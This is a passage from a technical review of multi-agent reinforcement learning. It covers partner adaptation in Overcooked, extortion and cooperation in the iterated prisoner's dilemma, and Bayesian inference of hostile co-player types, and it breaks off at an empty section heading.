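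The rate of soup delivery rose again in all three layouts tested after the partner was swapped. The original partner had spent most of its time on ingredients, but the agent had the new one spend most of its time serving. The agent's hidden states also moved towards those from episodes it had played with the second kind of partner from the start.

In half of the agent's training episodes, its partner was swapped at a random point between 30% and 70% of the way through. The agent could not predict when a swap would happen, but it had learned that partners change. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an agent trained only with constant partners would recover from a swap.

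The test is easy to reuse because the designer needs only two partners that call for opposite responses and a record of how well the agent does with the second partner when there is no swap. *CooT* (2025), a paper on a transformer that adapts using earlier episodes, runs a similar test in Overcooked but swaps partners between episodes. The partners had different habits, such as standing still or avoiding dishes. The agent needed 3.67 episodes on average, and at most six, to reach the return it would have had without the swap. That may be too slow for an agent that meets each partner only once.

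### Agents that cannot see their partner

In the third experiment, the ego agent was "blind". It saw only its own location, the direction it faced and what it was holding, and it could not assign subtasks. The partner only prepared ingredients, and partners differed in how often they acted at random. The six test partners did so 0%, 5%, 10%, 90%, 95% or 100% of the time.

Across the five layouts, blind recurrent agents trained with varied partners averaged 9.43 soups per episode. Those trained with one partner averaged 5.8, and blind agents without memory averaged 1.08. The last figure is probably weak evidence about partner modelling, since an agent that can neither see the pot nor remember what it has done will struggle to cook with any partner. The gap between 9.43 and 5.8 is more informative because both groups had memory and only the training pool differed.

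Mon-Williams and colleagues take this as evidence that blind agents model their partners too. However, they report only the number of soups for these agents, not an analysis of what their hidden states contained. The result does suggest that an agent can adapt without giving orders. A blind agent still had to choose how much of the cooking to do itself, and the best choice depended on its partner.

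### What the hidden states contained

To see what the sighted agents remembered, Mon-Williams and colleagues compared three kinds of recurrent agent:

- the full version, which trained with varied partners and could assign their subtasks;
- a single-partner version, which always trained with the same partner;
- a non-influential version, which trained with varied partners but could not assign their subtasks. Its partner changed subtask halfway through, so the agent could observe both abilities.

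The researchers recorded hidden states with 46 partners in the five layouts, using 20 random seeds for each combination. For various times t, they averaged the hidden states up to t and trained a linear probe to predict the partner's speed at one subtask from that average. They used 16 of the 20 seeds for training and measured the probe's accuracy on the other four.

At the start of an episode, the probes were no more accurate than one trained on random numbers. Accuracy then rose for all three agents, and was highest for the full version and lowest for the non-influential one. So an agent that had trained with many partners but could not influence them encoded less about partners' abilities than an agent that had trained with only one.

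This is probably because the information was barely relevant to the non-influential agent's reward, and Lambrechts and colleagues found that networks tend to lose such information. The ego agent therefore needs both a varied training pool and a decision where the best choice depends on the partner.

The single-partner result is also a reason to be cautious about probes. That agent had no reason to track a speed that never varied in training, yet a probe could recover some of it. The researchers compared their probes only with random numbers, not with an untrained network, so they could not tell how much of the accuracy came from training. A designer should treat flat probe accuracy as a sign of failure, but rising accuracy is encouraging only if it is higher than the accuracy from an untrained network.

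Altering an agent's memory tests more directly whether the policy uses what a probe finds. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with an agent playing Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and examined how the plan they could read from its memory changed. The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* describes an attempt to do the same with two agents heading for different corridors. By step five, a probe could identify the partner's goal with an F1 score of 0.903, where 1 is perfect and chance was about 0.34. But adding the probe's direction to the agent's memory did not change its longer-term behaviour.

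Mon-Williams and colleagues did not try such an intervention. Their best evidence that the agent used what it had encoded is that it assigned partners to the right jobs and changed the assignment after a swap.

### Does the finding hold elsewhere?

*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2025) also found that recurrent agents use their memory only when the task requires it. In its Prediction Game, four agents earn rewards for predicting one another's actions. Recurrent agents that learned together scored 9.97, but agents that saw nothing still scored 8.94, because the group had settled on a simple routine that required no observation. When the researchers replaced two of the recurrent agents with fixed policies, the score fell to 4.80.

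Tessera and colleagues then trained the same kind of network from scratch with two fixed partners. The partners repeated a cycle of actions from a random starting point, so the agents could not rely on a prior agreement. This time the recurrent agents learned to use their memory to identify the cycle, and they did better than agents without memory.

A direct comparison between plain recurrent agents and dedicated modules comes from Wang and colleagues. They trained a recurrent PPO agent, LIAM and MeLIBA with the same pools, tuned each method separately, and tested the results with unseen partners:

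| Environment | Result |
|---|---|
| Level-based foraging | All three performed similarly |
| Mini Hanabi, a small version of a card game about giving hints | LIAM and MeLIBA did markedly worse than the plain agent |
| Overcooked | MeLIBA did much better than the other two; LIAM beat the plain agent in one of two kitchens |

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to partners' roles. In Overcooked, one cook may fetch onions while the other delivers dishes, so the best response changes sharply with the partner. Elsewhere, the plain agent may already learn what it needs, and the extra loss can interfere with learning to earn reward. LIAM's earlier advantage in foraging did not reappear with these unseen partners.

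Mon-Williams and colleagues showed that a plain recurrent agent can learn about its partner, but they never compared it with an agent that had a dedicated encoder. Given the Overcooked result, one cannot conclude from their work that a plain agent learns as much as it could. Their agent could also assign the partner a role, whereas the agents in *JaxAHT* had to adapt to the role the partner took. A sensible approach is to build the plain recurrent agent first and keep an encoder only if it improves results with unseen partners.

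A separate module may also be easier to reuse across tasks. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) points out that many partner models describe preferences specific to one task, while a partner's capabilities can matter in several tasks. Mon-Williams and colleagues leave open whether a hidden state from one task would help the agent in another.

A record of past interactions is not enough by itself for an agent to adapt to a new partner. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) gave transformers such a record in OvercookedV2, a harder version of Overcooked with limited vision and changing recipes. With unseen partners, the transformers often did worse than random baselines and showed no clear improvement over time. Neither longer histories nor seeing the partner's actions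 solved the problem. However, these transformers had learned to predict actions in recorded games, so the result does not directly contradict findings about agents trained on reward.

The original Overcooked also has a problem as a test. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that agents fail with new partners in the original game largely because they reach situations they never saw in training. An agent that trained with only one partner may score badly for that reason alone. Mon-Williams and colleagues reduced this risk by randomising the starting state of each episode. Unfamiliar situations also would not easily explain why their agent changed its assignments after a swap.

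### Choosing the training pool

A more diverse training pool does not reliably improve coordination with unseen partners. In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) built the most behaviourally diverse of the pools they compared in Overcooked, but the resulting agent coordinated worse with unseen partners. *PopGen* (2026), however, reports that more diverse pools raised the reward with unseen partners in the same game, although the gains levelled off beyond four training partners.

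The two papers generate and measure diversity differently, which may explain the disagreement. Partners can move around the kitchen in very different ways and still require the same response from the ego agent. Their variety should matter only when it changes what the ego agent has to do. In *PopGen*, for example, the agent served the soup when its partner fetched onions, and fetched onions when its partner took the dish.

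One way to check for useful variety among partners is to train a best response to each one and then test it with all the others. If one response works well with every partner, the ego agent gains little from telling them apart.

### Partners that adapt to the agent

The partners discussed so far had fixed policies, but human partners adjust to the agent while it adjusts to them. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) tested agents with adaptive partners in a version of Overcooked where two cooks must settle on one of three recipes without talking. Existing methods succeeded in about 95% of episodes with fixed partners, but agents trained only with fixed partners succeeded in 35% to 63% of episodes with unseen adaptive ones.

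The adaptive partners had learned to wait and see what the other cook would do. If an ego agent had learned the same habit, the two could end up waiting for each other. When Biswas and colleagues trained the ego agents with adaptive partners instead, a generalist agent with no explicit partner model went from 53% to 87%, and LIAM went from 50% to 70%. In this experiment, changing the training partners helped far more than adding LIAM's encoder.

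*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) proposes a procedure for creating adaptive partners. The procedure relies on conventions, which are ways of doing a task that work only if both partners follow them, like driving on the same side of the road.

1. Train a set of policies in self-play. Each usually settles on one convention.
2. Pair every policy with every other and record the returns in a matrix, X_ij = U(π_i, π_j). Policies with similar rows get on with the same partners, so treat them as following the same convention.
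3. Create adaptive partners by training each one with policies from a random selection of conventions. The selection should contain more than one convention but not all of them.
4. Train the ego agent with the fixed and the adaptive partners together.

The resulting agent tries a better convention to see if its partner will follow, and gives way if the partner won't. When some conventions were better than others, Sriraman and colleagues report gains of 10–50% with adaptive partners and losses of 0–5% with fixed ones. The losses can be larger, as in one version of a manufacturing task where the agent scored about 74 with fixed partners, against 81 for the best alternative. When all conventions were equally good, steering the partner helped little.

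Biswas and colleagues saw similar behaviour when each partner could make only some of the recipes. The ego agent picked up one ingredient and held it. Partners that could use it fetched the matching ingredient after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 for those that could not, and the ego agent often changed recipe in response. This works because the partner has no reason to fake its reaction.

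The training also helped the agent cooperate with people. In a study with 25 participants, teams completed a dish in 79.6% of episodes with the NestRL agent and 52.0% with PACE, the strongest of the existing methods. Success tended to rise over the five episodes of a round with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE.

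## Training for cooperation when interests conflict

The two cooks in Overcooked share every reward, so neither gains by misleading the other. When interests partly conflict, an agent can also use what it learns about a co-player to take advantage of it. Researchers mostly study this in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where two players repeatedly choose, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, use these payoffs, with the ego agent's first:

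| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ego agent cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Ego agent defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. In a single round, defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so two selfish players both defect and get 0 each, when they could have had 1 each by cooperating.

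Repeating the game makes cooperation possible because players can respond to earlier moves. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players earn 1 a round, and neither can gain by switching strategies if later rounds matter enough. But two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, and a learning algorithm may end up at either outcome.

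### Why independent learners defect

Cooperating loses the ego agent one point now, so it is worthwhile only if it makes the co-player sufficiently more likely to cooperate later. Suppose the co-player reacts only to the ego agent's last move, cooperating with probability p after cooperation and q after defection. Ignoring discounting, each act of cooperation brings back an expected 2(p − q) points, so it is worthwhile only if p − q is more than a half. If p and q are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the probability of this is one in eight.

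An independent learner that starts out against such a co-player will therefore usually learn to defect. The co-player also learns to defect, and soon neither has any cooperation to reward. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) ran 50 pairs of independent learners. The learners averaged 0.02 points a round, which is almost complete mutual defection, after adding 2 points to match the scale above. This difference in payoffs does not change the incentives.

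### Extortion

An agent that adapts to its co-player can do better than this, but adapting also exposes it to extortion. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that one player can force a linear relation between the two players' scores, whatever the other does. An extortionate player enforces a relation that favours itself.

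For example, suppose an extortioner cooperates 80% of the time after its co-player has cooperated, and never after it has defected. Over a long game, the average scores per round are:

| How often the co-player cooperates | Extortioner's score | Co-player's score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| Half the time | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Always | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The extortioner always gets twice as much as the co-player. Even so, the co-player's best response is to cooperate every time, and an agent that learns only to raise its own score will end up cooperating. It could resist if it took into account that the extortioner might change its policy too. If it refused to cooperate, it would lose 0.6 points a round, but the extortioner would lose 1.2.

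If two of these extortioners play each other, they soon stop cooperating and both score 0. Either would do better by cooperating more, since a player who always cooperates with an extortioner gets 0.6. This gives some intuition for why, in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024), two agents that had learned to extort others learned to cooperate when trained against each other.

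Meulemans and colleagues distinguished naive learners, which treat the co-player as fixed, from learning-aware agents, which observe many games and can learn how their own behaviour changes the co-player's. Learning-aware agents learned to extort naive ones, even when they started out always defecting. Groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection, but groups containing both kinds reached cooperation because the naive learners gave the others a reason to stop defecting.

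### One agent in both roles

Weis and colleagues asked whether an ordinary recurrent agent could both adapt to its co-player within a game, much as a naive learner would, and learn over many games to influence how others adapt. Its hidden state allows the first, and changes to its weights during training between games allow the second.

Each game lasted 100 rounds. A learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against random fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent received no label identifying its co-player, so it had to work out whom it faced from the co-player's moves.

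Weis and colleagues trained some agents with A2C and others with a new method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). PPI uses a GRU with 128 hidden units to predict how the game will continue. It works as follows:

1. Pretrain the GRU on 200,000 games between random fixed strategies. It learns to predict the next observation, the next reward and the agent's own next action. The observation includes the co-player's last move, so the GRU also learns to predict the co-player.
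2. During play, use the GRU to simulate the next 15 rounds after each possible action, several times over. The average return from these simulations is Q(τ_t, a), the estimated value of action a after history τ_t.
3. Choose an action with probability π(a | τ_t) = p(a | τ_t) · exp(βQ(τ_t, a)) / Z. Here p is the GRU's prediction of the agent's own action, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.
4. Collect 20,000 games played this way and add them to the earlier data.
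5. Reset the GRU's weights, train it on all the data, and return to step 2. Weis and colleagues did this for 30 phases.

The simulations are useful because they include the co-player's likely reactions. Defection may earn an extra point now, but if the GRU has learned that this co-player retaliates, the simulated rounds will include the points later lost to retaliation.

The formula in step 3 balances a higher return against staying close to what the GRU predicts the agent would do anyway. It maximises the expected value of Q minus KL(π ‖ p)/β. Weis and colleagues set β to 0.01, which keeps each change to the policy small. If the GRU gives both actions a probability of 50% and Q is 10 points higher for cooperating, the probability of cooperating rises to about 52.5%. Retraining then moves the GRU's predictions some of the way towards the new policy, so the policy can keep improving from one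 phase to the next.

Both the PPI and the A2C agents learned to cooperate with other learning agents. Since A2C is a standard algorithm, its success suggests that the training pool mattered more than the details of PPI.

### Testing the explanation

Weis and colleagues proposed that varied co-players teach an agent to adapt within a game, that adapting makes it open to extortion, and that mutual extortion then leads to cooperation. They tested each link separately:

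- **Adapting within a game.** They trained a PPI agent only against random fixed strategies. When it then met particular fixed strategies, it quickly found the best response to each during the game.
- **Extortion.** They froze that agent and trained a new one only against it. The new agent learned to push the frozen one into unfair cooperation and took the larger share of the reward.
- **Cooperation.** They then trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each drew more cooperation out of the other during a game, and the weight updates reinforced the change.

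In the full experiment, the agents showed a similar pattern partway through training. They tried to extort each other early in a game and cooperated more as it went on. They mostly defected against fixed strategies that did not reward cooperation the way tit-for-tat does.

The evidence for A2C is less clear. The PPI exploiter earned about 0.9 points a round, which was more than its victim but less than the 1 point that fair cooperation would have given it. The A2C exploiter earned more than fair cooperation would have, at about 1.25 points a round, but Weis and colleagues thought its irregular play looked more like a complex adversarial strategy than regular extortion. When two A2C extortioners trained together, they moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later returned to defection.

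### Two changes that bring back defection

Weis and colleagues also removed parts of the training to test whether agents would still cooperate. When agents trained only against another learning agent, with no fixed strategies in the pool, they ended in mutual defection. For the PPI agents, the researchers also replaced the pretraining games with random sequences of actions, so that result does not isolate the effect of the pool. The A2C agents, which had no such pretraining, also defected.

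In the other version, the pool stayed the same, but the agent was told at the start of each game whom it was facing. It received the probabilities that defined the opponent's strategy if that strategy was fixed, or a row of zeros if the opponent was a learning agent. These agents also ended in mutual defection, even though they had more information than the ones that cooperated.

Weis and colleagues conclude that having to infer the co-player's strategy is critical for cooperation. An agent that already knows the strategy does not need to learn how to adapt during a game, so other agents cannot extort it. However, the label also let the agent learn one way of playing against fixed strategies and another against learning agents, which may be enough to bring back defection. Telling the agent only whether its co-player was fixed or learning could separate these explanations, because the agent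 would still have to infer which fixed strategy it faced.

If a simulator provides every co-player's type, giving it to the policy as an input could remove the pressure to infer types from behaviour, which produced cooperation here. If the type is used only as a target for an encoder to predict, the agent would still have to infer it from behaviour, although Weis and colleagues did not test this.

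### LOLA and M-FOS

Earlier methods of reaching cooperation modelled the co-player's learning more directly. LOLA, which Foerster and colleagues introduced, assumes that the co-player is about to take one naive learning step. Writing φ for the parameters of a policy, the ego agent i maximises

U_i(φ_i, φ_j + Δφ_j), where Δφ_j = η ∇_{φ_j} U_j(φ_i, φ_j).

The term Δφ_j is the co-player's expected update and η is its step size. Because the update depends on φ_i, the ego agent can differentiate through it and find changes to its own policy that steer the co-player's learning. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged 0.94 points a round, mostly by learning something close to tit-for-tat.

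The basic version of LOLA needs the co-player's parameters, which an opponent is unlikely to share. Foerster and colleagues also estimated them from behaviour in the Coin Game, where taking a coin of the other player's colour deducts 2 points from that player's score. LOLA agents with the true parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, but with estimated parameters this fell to about 60%. Naive learners took coins of either colour indiscriminately. LOLA also assumes that the co-player is a naive learner. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) points out that this is wrong for any other kind of co-player, including another LOLA agent.

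*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (M-FOS; Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) avoids both problems by learning from experience how a co-player changes over many updates. It treats each complete game as one step in a longer game, in which the agent's move is to choose its policy for the next game. Over 100 updates, M-FOS averaged 1.49 points a round against a naive learner, which averaged −0.14. The naive learner would have done better by always defecting, but M-FOS kept changing its policy faster than the learner could adjust. Two M-FOS agents scored 0.99 each, after training that began with naive learners and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents.

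M-FOS also exploited LOLA, scoring 1.27 to LOLA's −0.09. Foerster and colleagues had found that a LOLA agent reasoning one level deeper gained nothing against ordinary LOLA, but they warned that an adversary using a global search might. The version of M-FOS that exploited LOLA used such a search, a genetic algorithm. A version trained with PPO cooperated with LOLA instead, and each scored about 0.97 points.

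Meulemans and colleagues later found that mutual extortion doesn't always lead to cooperation. LOLA agents that looked only a few updates ahead cooperated, but those that looked many updates ahead tried to extort each other and both scored badly. Each agent assumed its co-player was a naive learner, and this assumption became less accurate the further ahead it looked. Cooperation seems to require that each agent's training reflects how the other responds. The method of Weis and colleagues achieves this by having agents play one another, and it needs neither access to anyone's parameters nor a fixed division into naive and learning-aware agents.

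### How far the result reaches

Weis and colleagues tested only one small game, with two players, two actions and a complete record of past moves. The closest evidence from a larger game comes from Meulemans and colleagues, who trained agents in CleanUp-lite. In this game, two players collect apples, which grow faster if someone cleans a river, and either player can temporarily freeze the other. Learning-aware agents that trained in a mixed group shared the cleaning more fairly and froze each other less often than agents trained with earlier methods. However, the learning-aware agents used a learning rule designed to account for how co-players update, so the result does not show that the simpler method would work in CleanUp-lite.

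The fixed length of the game could also undermine cooperation. If both players know that a game has 100 rounds, each should defect in the last one, because nobody can retaliate. That removes the reason to cooperate in round 99, and so on back to the first round. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end. A more capable agent could learn to count the rounds, and cooperation might then break down from the last round backwards. Ending each game at a random time would remove this problem.

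Weis and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, PPI has stable points at which no agent's model can improve locally, given the data that the agents' behaviour produces. The proof does not show that these points are cooperative, so the evidence for cooperation comes only from the experiments. An agent can perfectly predict the games it plays and still be wrong about what would happen if it acted differently.

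More seriously for anyone deploying such an agent, the method works by making agents open to extortion. As with the foe in the red room, the way an agent adapts is a pattern that another player can learn. The problem also arises outside the prisoner's dilemma. *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game* (2025) simulated firms deciding how much to produce and found that a fixed strategy that ties the firms' profits together can drive an adapting rival to the cooperative level of output.

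Weis and colleagues trained exploiters only against agents that had learned from fixed strategies. The final, cooperative agents had met other would-be extortioners in training, which may have made them harder to exploit, but the researchers did not test this by freezing those agents and training a new exploiter against them. A designer would also need some way to limit losses to an exploiter.

Mutual extortion also requires two players that each want the other's cooperation. An attacker that wants only to make the ego agent lose doesn't want its cooperation, so this kind of training gives little reason to expect the attacker to cooperate.

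### Language-model agents

Language models can also adapt to a co-player within a conversation, so the same training might work for them. In a March 2026 interview with VentureBeat, Meulemans, who co-wrote the new paper, said developers could reproduce the effect with standard algorithms such as GRPO, which is widely used to train language models. The agents in the experiment were small GRUs, not language models as the article says, so his claim is still a prediction.

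Testing it will require care because language models often cooperate without this training. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that agents tended to cooperate instead of settling into a Nash equilibrium when the prompt covered several rounds and the game was not zero-sum, though this depended on the prompt and the model. Cooperation by a language model is therefore weak evidence for the mechanism that Weis and colleagues describe. A better test would train the same model with and without varied fixed opponents, and check whether cooperation disappears when the model is told which opponent it is facing.

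A tendency to cooperate can also be a weakness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, both old models, were more cooperative than people and especially forgiving of opponents that defected only occasionally. The extortioner in the example above defects in only a fifth of rounds against a player who always cooperates. Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, also report that one language-model agent can steer another's learning through interaction alone, which matters for any agent that continues to learn after deployment.

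One advantage of studying language models is that their reasoning is available as text. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) has a model play 30-round games against five fixed strategies, telling it only that the game will probably continue. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers estimate how likely the model thinks a given opponent strategy is and how likely the model is to defect. These estimates could help explain failures to cooperate, since a model may identify its opponent correctly and still not act on that inference.

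## Inferring a hidden type from observed actions

An observed action is often weaker evidence of a co-player's type than defection in the prisoner's dilemma, which is at least unfriendly. Both attackers and harmless people walk towards checkpoints, so the ego agent has to judge how much more often an attacker would do it. The agent can keep an explicit belief about the co-player's type and update it with Bayes' rule, instead of relying on a recurrent network's hidden state.

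### Updating the belief after each action

Take one ego agent and one co-player, which is either hostile or neutral and never changes type. The ego agent needs a prior b_0, which is the probability that the co-player is hostile before it has done anything. It also needs a policy for each type, π_H(a | s) for hostile and π_N(a | s) for neutral. After the co-player takes action a_t in state s_t, the new belief that it is hostile is

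b_{t+1} = b_t π_H(a_t | s_t) / [ b_t π_H(a_t | s_t) + (1 − b_t) π_N(a_t | s_t) ].

The arithmetic is easier with odds, b / (1 − b), because each action multiplies them by π_H(a_t | s_t) / π_N(a_t | s_t).

Suppose one co-player in ten is hostile. At each step, a hostile co-player approaches with probability 0.6 and a neutral one with probability 0.3, and otherwise they wait. The odds start at 1 to 9, and each approach doubles them. After four approaches in a row they are 16 to 9, a belief of 0.64:

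| Approaches in a row | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the co-player is hostile | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Waiting is also evidence, because a hostile co-player waits with probability 0.4 and a neutral one with probability 0.7. Each wait therefore multiplies the odds that the co-player is hostile by 4/7. One wait after four approaches lowers the probability that it is hostile to 0.50.

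Even a hostile co-player would approach seven times in a row less than 3% of the time. With its usual mixture of approaching and waiting, the odds that it is hostile grow by about 21% a step on average, so the belief takes about 25 steps to reach 0.93. With a lower prior of one hostile co-player in a hundred, seven straight approaches would raise the belief to only 0.56.

If the hostile policy is identical to the neutral one, each action is equally likely under both types. Every observation then multiplies the odds by 1, so the belief stays at 0.1 no matter how many actions are observed.

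That result assumes the ego agent knows that a hostile co-player would behave this way. If it still expects a hostile co-player to approach 60% of the time, the copying makes it more confident that an attacker is harmless. After a typical ten steps, with three approaches and seven waits, its belief that the co-player is hostile falls from 0.1 to below 0.02.

The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. The belief about a courier who always walks straight to the gate would reach 0.93 after seven steps, because Bayes' rule can only compare the types it has been given. A series of actions that is improbable under every type is a useful warning sign. The belief then shows only which type fits least badly, and the designer may need to add another.

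### Building the type policies by hand

The update is simple once the type policies exist, so most of the difficulty is in getting them. *Active Perception in Adversarial Scenarios using Maximum Entropy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shen and How, 2019) uses handwritten policies for a simulated checkpoint. The opponent starts 12 units away and chooses in each of ten rounds whether to stay or proceed. Before each choice, the ego agent gives a hand signal, uses a loudspeaker or sets off a flare. A stronger signal is more likely to stop a neutral opponent, but using it on one carries a larger penalty.

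The first two columns of figures in the table below come from the checkpoint study. The last column shows how the odds change when the opponent proceeds, if we also assume that a hostile opponent proceeds 60% of the time regardless of the signal.

| Signal | Chance that a neutral person proceeds | Cost if the person is neutral | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand signal | 0.40 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
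| Loudspeaker | 0.25 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Flare | 0.10 | 0.7 | 6 |

The ego agent can therefore give up some reward for better evidence, which is important when it has only ten rounds. To encourage this, Shen and How subtracted the entropy of the belief from the reward. Entropy is highest at a belief of 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1, so the agent received more reward when it was more certain. But this term depends only on the belief, so an agent that is certain and wrong gets as much from it as one that is equally certain and right.

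Shen and How assumed that a reasonably accurate model of neutral behaviour was available. For the hostile type, they combined two policies. One, π_goal, heads for the checkpoint, and the other is the neutral policy. The hostile policy minimises

KL(π ‖ π_goal) + β KL(π ‖ π_N),

which gives

π_H ∝ π_goal^{1/(1+β)} · π_N^{β/(1+β)}.

With β = 1 the two policies have equal weight, and with β = 2 the neutral policy has twice the weight. A second parameter, α, controls how reliably π_goal picks the best action. During training, Shen and How drew both parameters at random between 1 and 2, so that the ego agent faced a range of attackers.

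For the belief update, however, they used a single hostile policy averaged over that range. Inferring α and β as well would have taken a lot of computation, and they doubted it would help, since a real adversary might not fit their formula. They described having to specify an opponent model as a limitation, and set out to learn the model through self-play instead.

### Learning the type policies through self-play

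Shen and How developed that idea in the preprint that introduced the example of the police officer and the terrorist. The ego agent and its possible opponents train against each other, so the designer has to specify what each type wants but not how it will behave. The method works roughly as follows:

1. Create several opponent policies for each type. Such a set is called an ensemble.
2. In each training episode, pair the ego agent with a policy drawn at random from the ensemble. The ego agent learns to maximise its average return over the K policies, (1/K) Σ_k U_i(π_i, π_j^(k)), while each opponent policy learns to maximise its own.
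3. Distil each ensemble into its average policy. To do this, record the probabilities that the opponents gave to their actions, and train one network per type to reproduce them.
4. Use these average policies as π_H and π_N in Bayes' rule, and give the resulting belief to the ego agent's policy.
5. Keep training both sides, so that the opponent models keep up with the opponents.

An ensemble is useful only if its members differ, and step 2 doesn't ensure that they do. Shen and How therefore gave each opponent policy a different discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. They also made randomly altered copies of the policies and added the copies' games to a shared store of experience that every opponent policy could learn from.

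Self-play removes the need to collect data from real opponents, which is a big advantage when modelling attackers, since recordings of them tend to be rare. It is less clearly suited to the neutral type, because harmless people don't behave like agents trained to beat a guard, and there is usually plenty of data on what they do. A designer could fit the neutral policy to recorded behaviour and use self-play only for the hostile policy.

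### What the average policy loses

Distillation keeps the update's computation low, because the ego agent runs only one network per type, however large the ensemble is. But an opponent normally follows one policy throughout an episode, while a simple average models it as if it might switch policies at every step.

Suppose the hostile ensemble has two equally likely members. One approaches 90% of the time and the other 30%, the same as a neutral co-player. Their average is the 60% from the earlier example, so an update that uses the average reaches a 0.93 belief that the co-player is hostile after seven straight approaches. An update that tracked each member separately would reach 0.99, because the first few approaches would already shift belief towards the member that approaches more often.

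The difference is more serious when the attacker is the slower one. With the average policy, the belief that the opponent is hostile falls towards zero, as it did with the copying attacker above. With separate tracking, the fast attacker is ruled out but the slow one remains possible, and the total belief settles near 0.05. This is correct because half of the hostile co-players have been ruled out.

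In practice, the loss may be smaller than in this example. A policy that often reaches a particular state supplies more of the data recorded there, so the distilled network gives that policy more weight in that state. But for an ensemble of only a few policies, tracking each one separately takes little extra computation and seems safer.

### Averaging the reward over the belief

An explicit belief can also make learning more stable. In the usual approach, the ego agent learns from the reward it actually receives, which depends on the opponent's true type. Shen and How instead use the belief-space reward, which averages over the possible types:

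r(b, a) = Σ_θ b(θ) r(θ, a).

For example, suppose that stopping a hostile co-player earns 10 points and stopping a neutral one loses 20. If the agent believes with probability 0.64 that the co-player is hostile, the average reward for stopping it is 0.64 × 10 − 0.36 × 20 = −0.8, so letting the co-player pass is slightly better if that earns 0. An agent that learns from actual rewards gets either 10 or −20 each time it stops the co-player, with a standard deviation of 14.4, and needs about 200 such episodes to estimate the average to within a point or so. The belief-space reward is −0.8 every time, so the agent doesn't need to average over the hidden type. This removes only the noise that comes from the hidden type, and other randomness remains.

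This works only if the belief is accurate. Suppose a faulty opponent model assigns a 0.7 probability of being hostile to co-players who are hostile only half the time. The belief-space reward for stopping them is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so the agent learns to stop them, but it actually loses an average of 5 points each time. Shen and How describe such a policy as optimal in the agent's "imagined world".

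The agent's training reward would not reveal this error, because the same faulty belief produces both the decision and the score. An agent that learned from actual rewards would eventually discover that stopping people at 0.7 isn't worthwhile. A sensible precaution is to train with the belief-space reward but record actual rewards separately, and to check whether co-players to whom the agent assigns a 0.7 probability of being hostile are hostile about 70% of the time. This check is easy in a simulator, where every type is known, but it doesn't show whether the beliefs are accurate for attackers that behave differently from the simulated ones.

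### Measuring robustness with a fresh opponent

A high training reward may only mean that the ego agent has overfitted to its training opponents. Shen and How therefore measure robustness in a different way:

1. Freeze the trained ego agent.
2. Train a new opponent against it.
3. Record what each side earns. A robust ego agent keeps most of its reward, and the new opponent gains little.

This test is harder than pairing the agent with an unseen co-player of the kind used in Overcooked, because the new opponent learns specifically to beat the agent. The result still does not guarantee a limit on the agent's losses, since the learning algorithm may miss the best attack and a better-trained opponent could make the agent lose more.

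In the checkpoint study, Shen and How made the test even harder by letting the new adversary see the ego agent's belief. They varied the weight it gave to reaching the checkpoint relative to hurting the ego agent. At every setting, the ego agent did slightly better than a planner designed to tolerate small errors in its opponent model. Its advantage over that planner was much larger against a hand-written opponent that chose its actions to mislead.

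For the ensemble method, Shen and How also used this measure during training, to decide which opponents to keep. At each stage they randomly removed a policy from the ensemble, brought back one they had removed earlier, or swapped two. They then trained a fresh opponent and computed

ρ = −(ego agent's reward) + 0.1 × (fresh opponent's reward) + K,

where K is again the number of policies. Lower is better, so an extra opponent has to improve the ego agent's reward by about a point to be worth keeping. Changes that lowered ρ were always accepted. Changes that raised it were sometimes accepted early on, so that the search didn't get stuck, but hardly ever towards the end. This is expensive, because every comparison requires training another opponent, and the result is noisy.

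### The officer and the cloaked opponent

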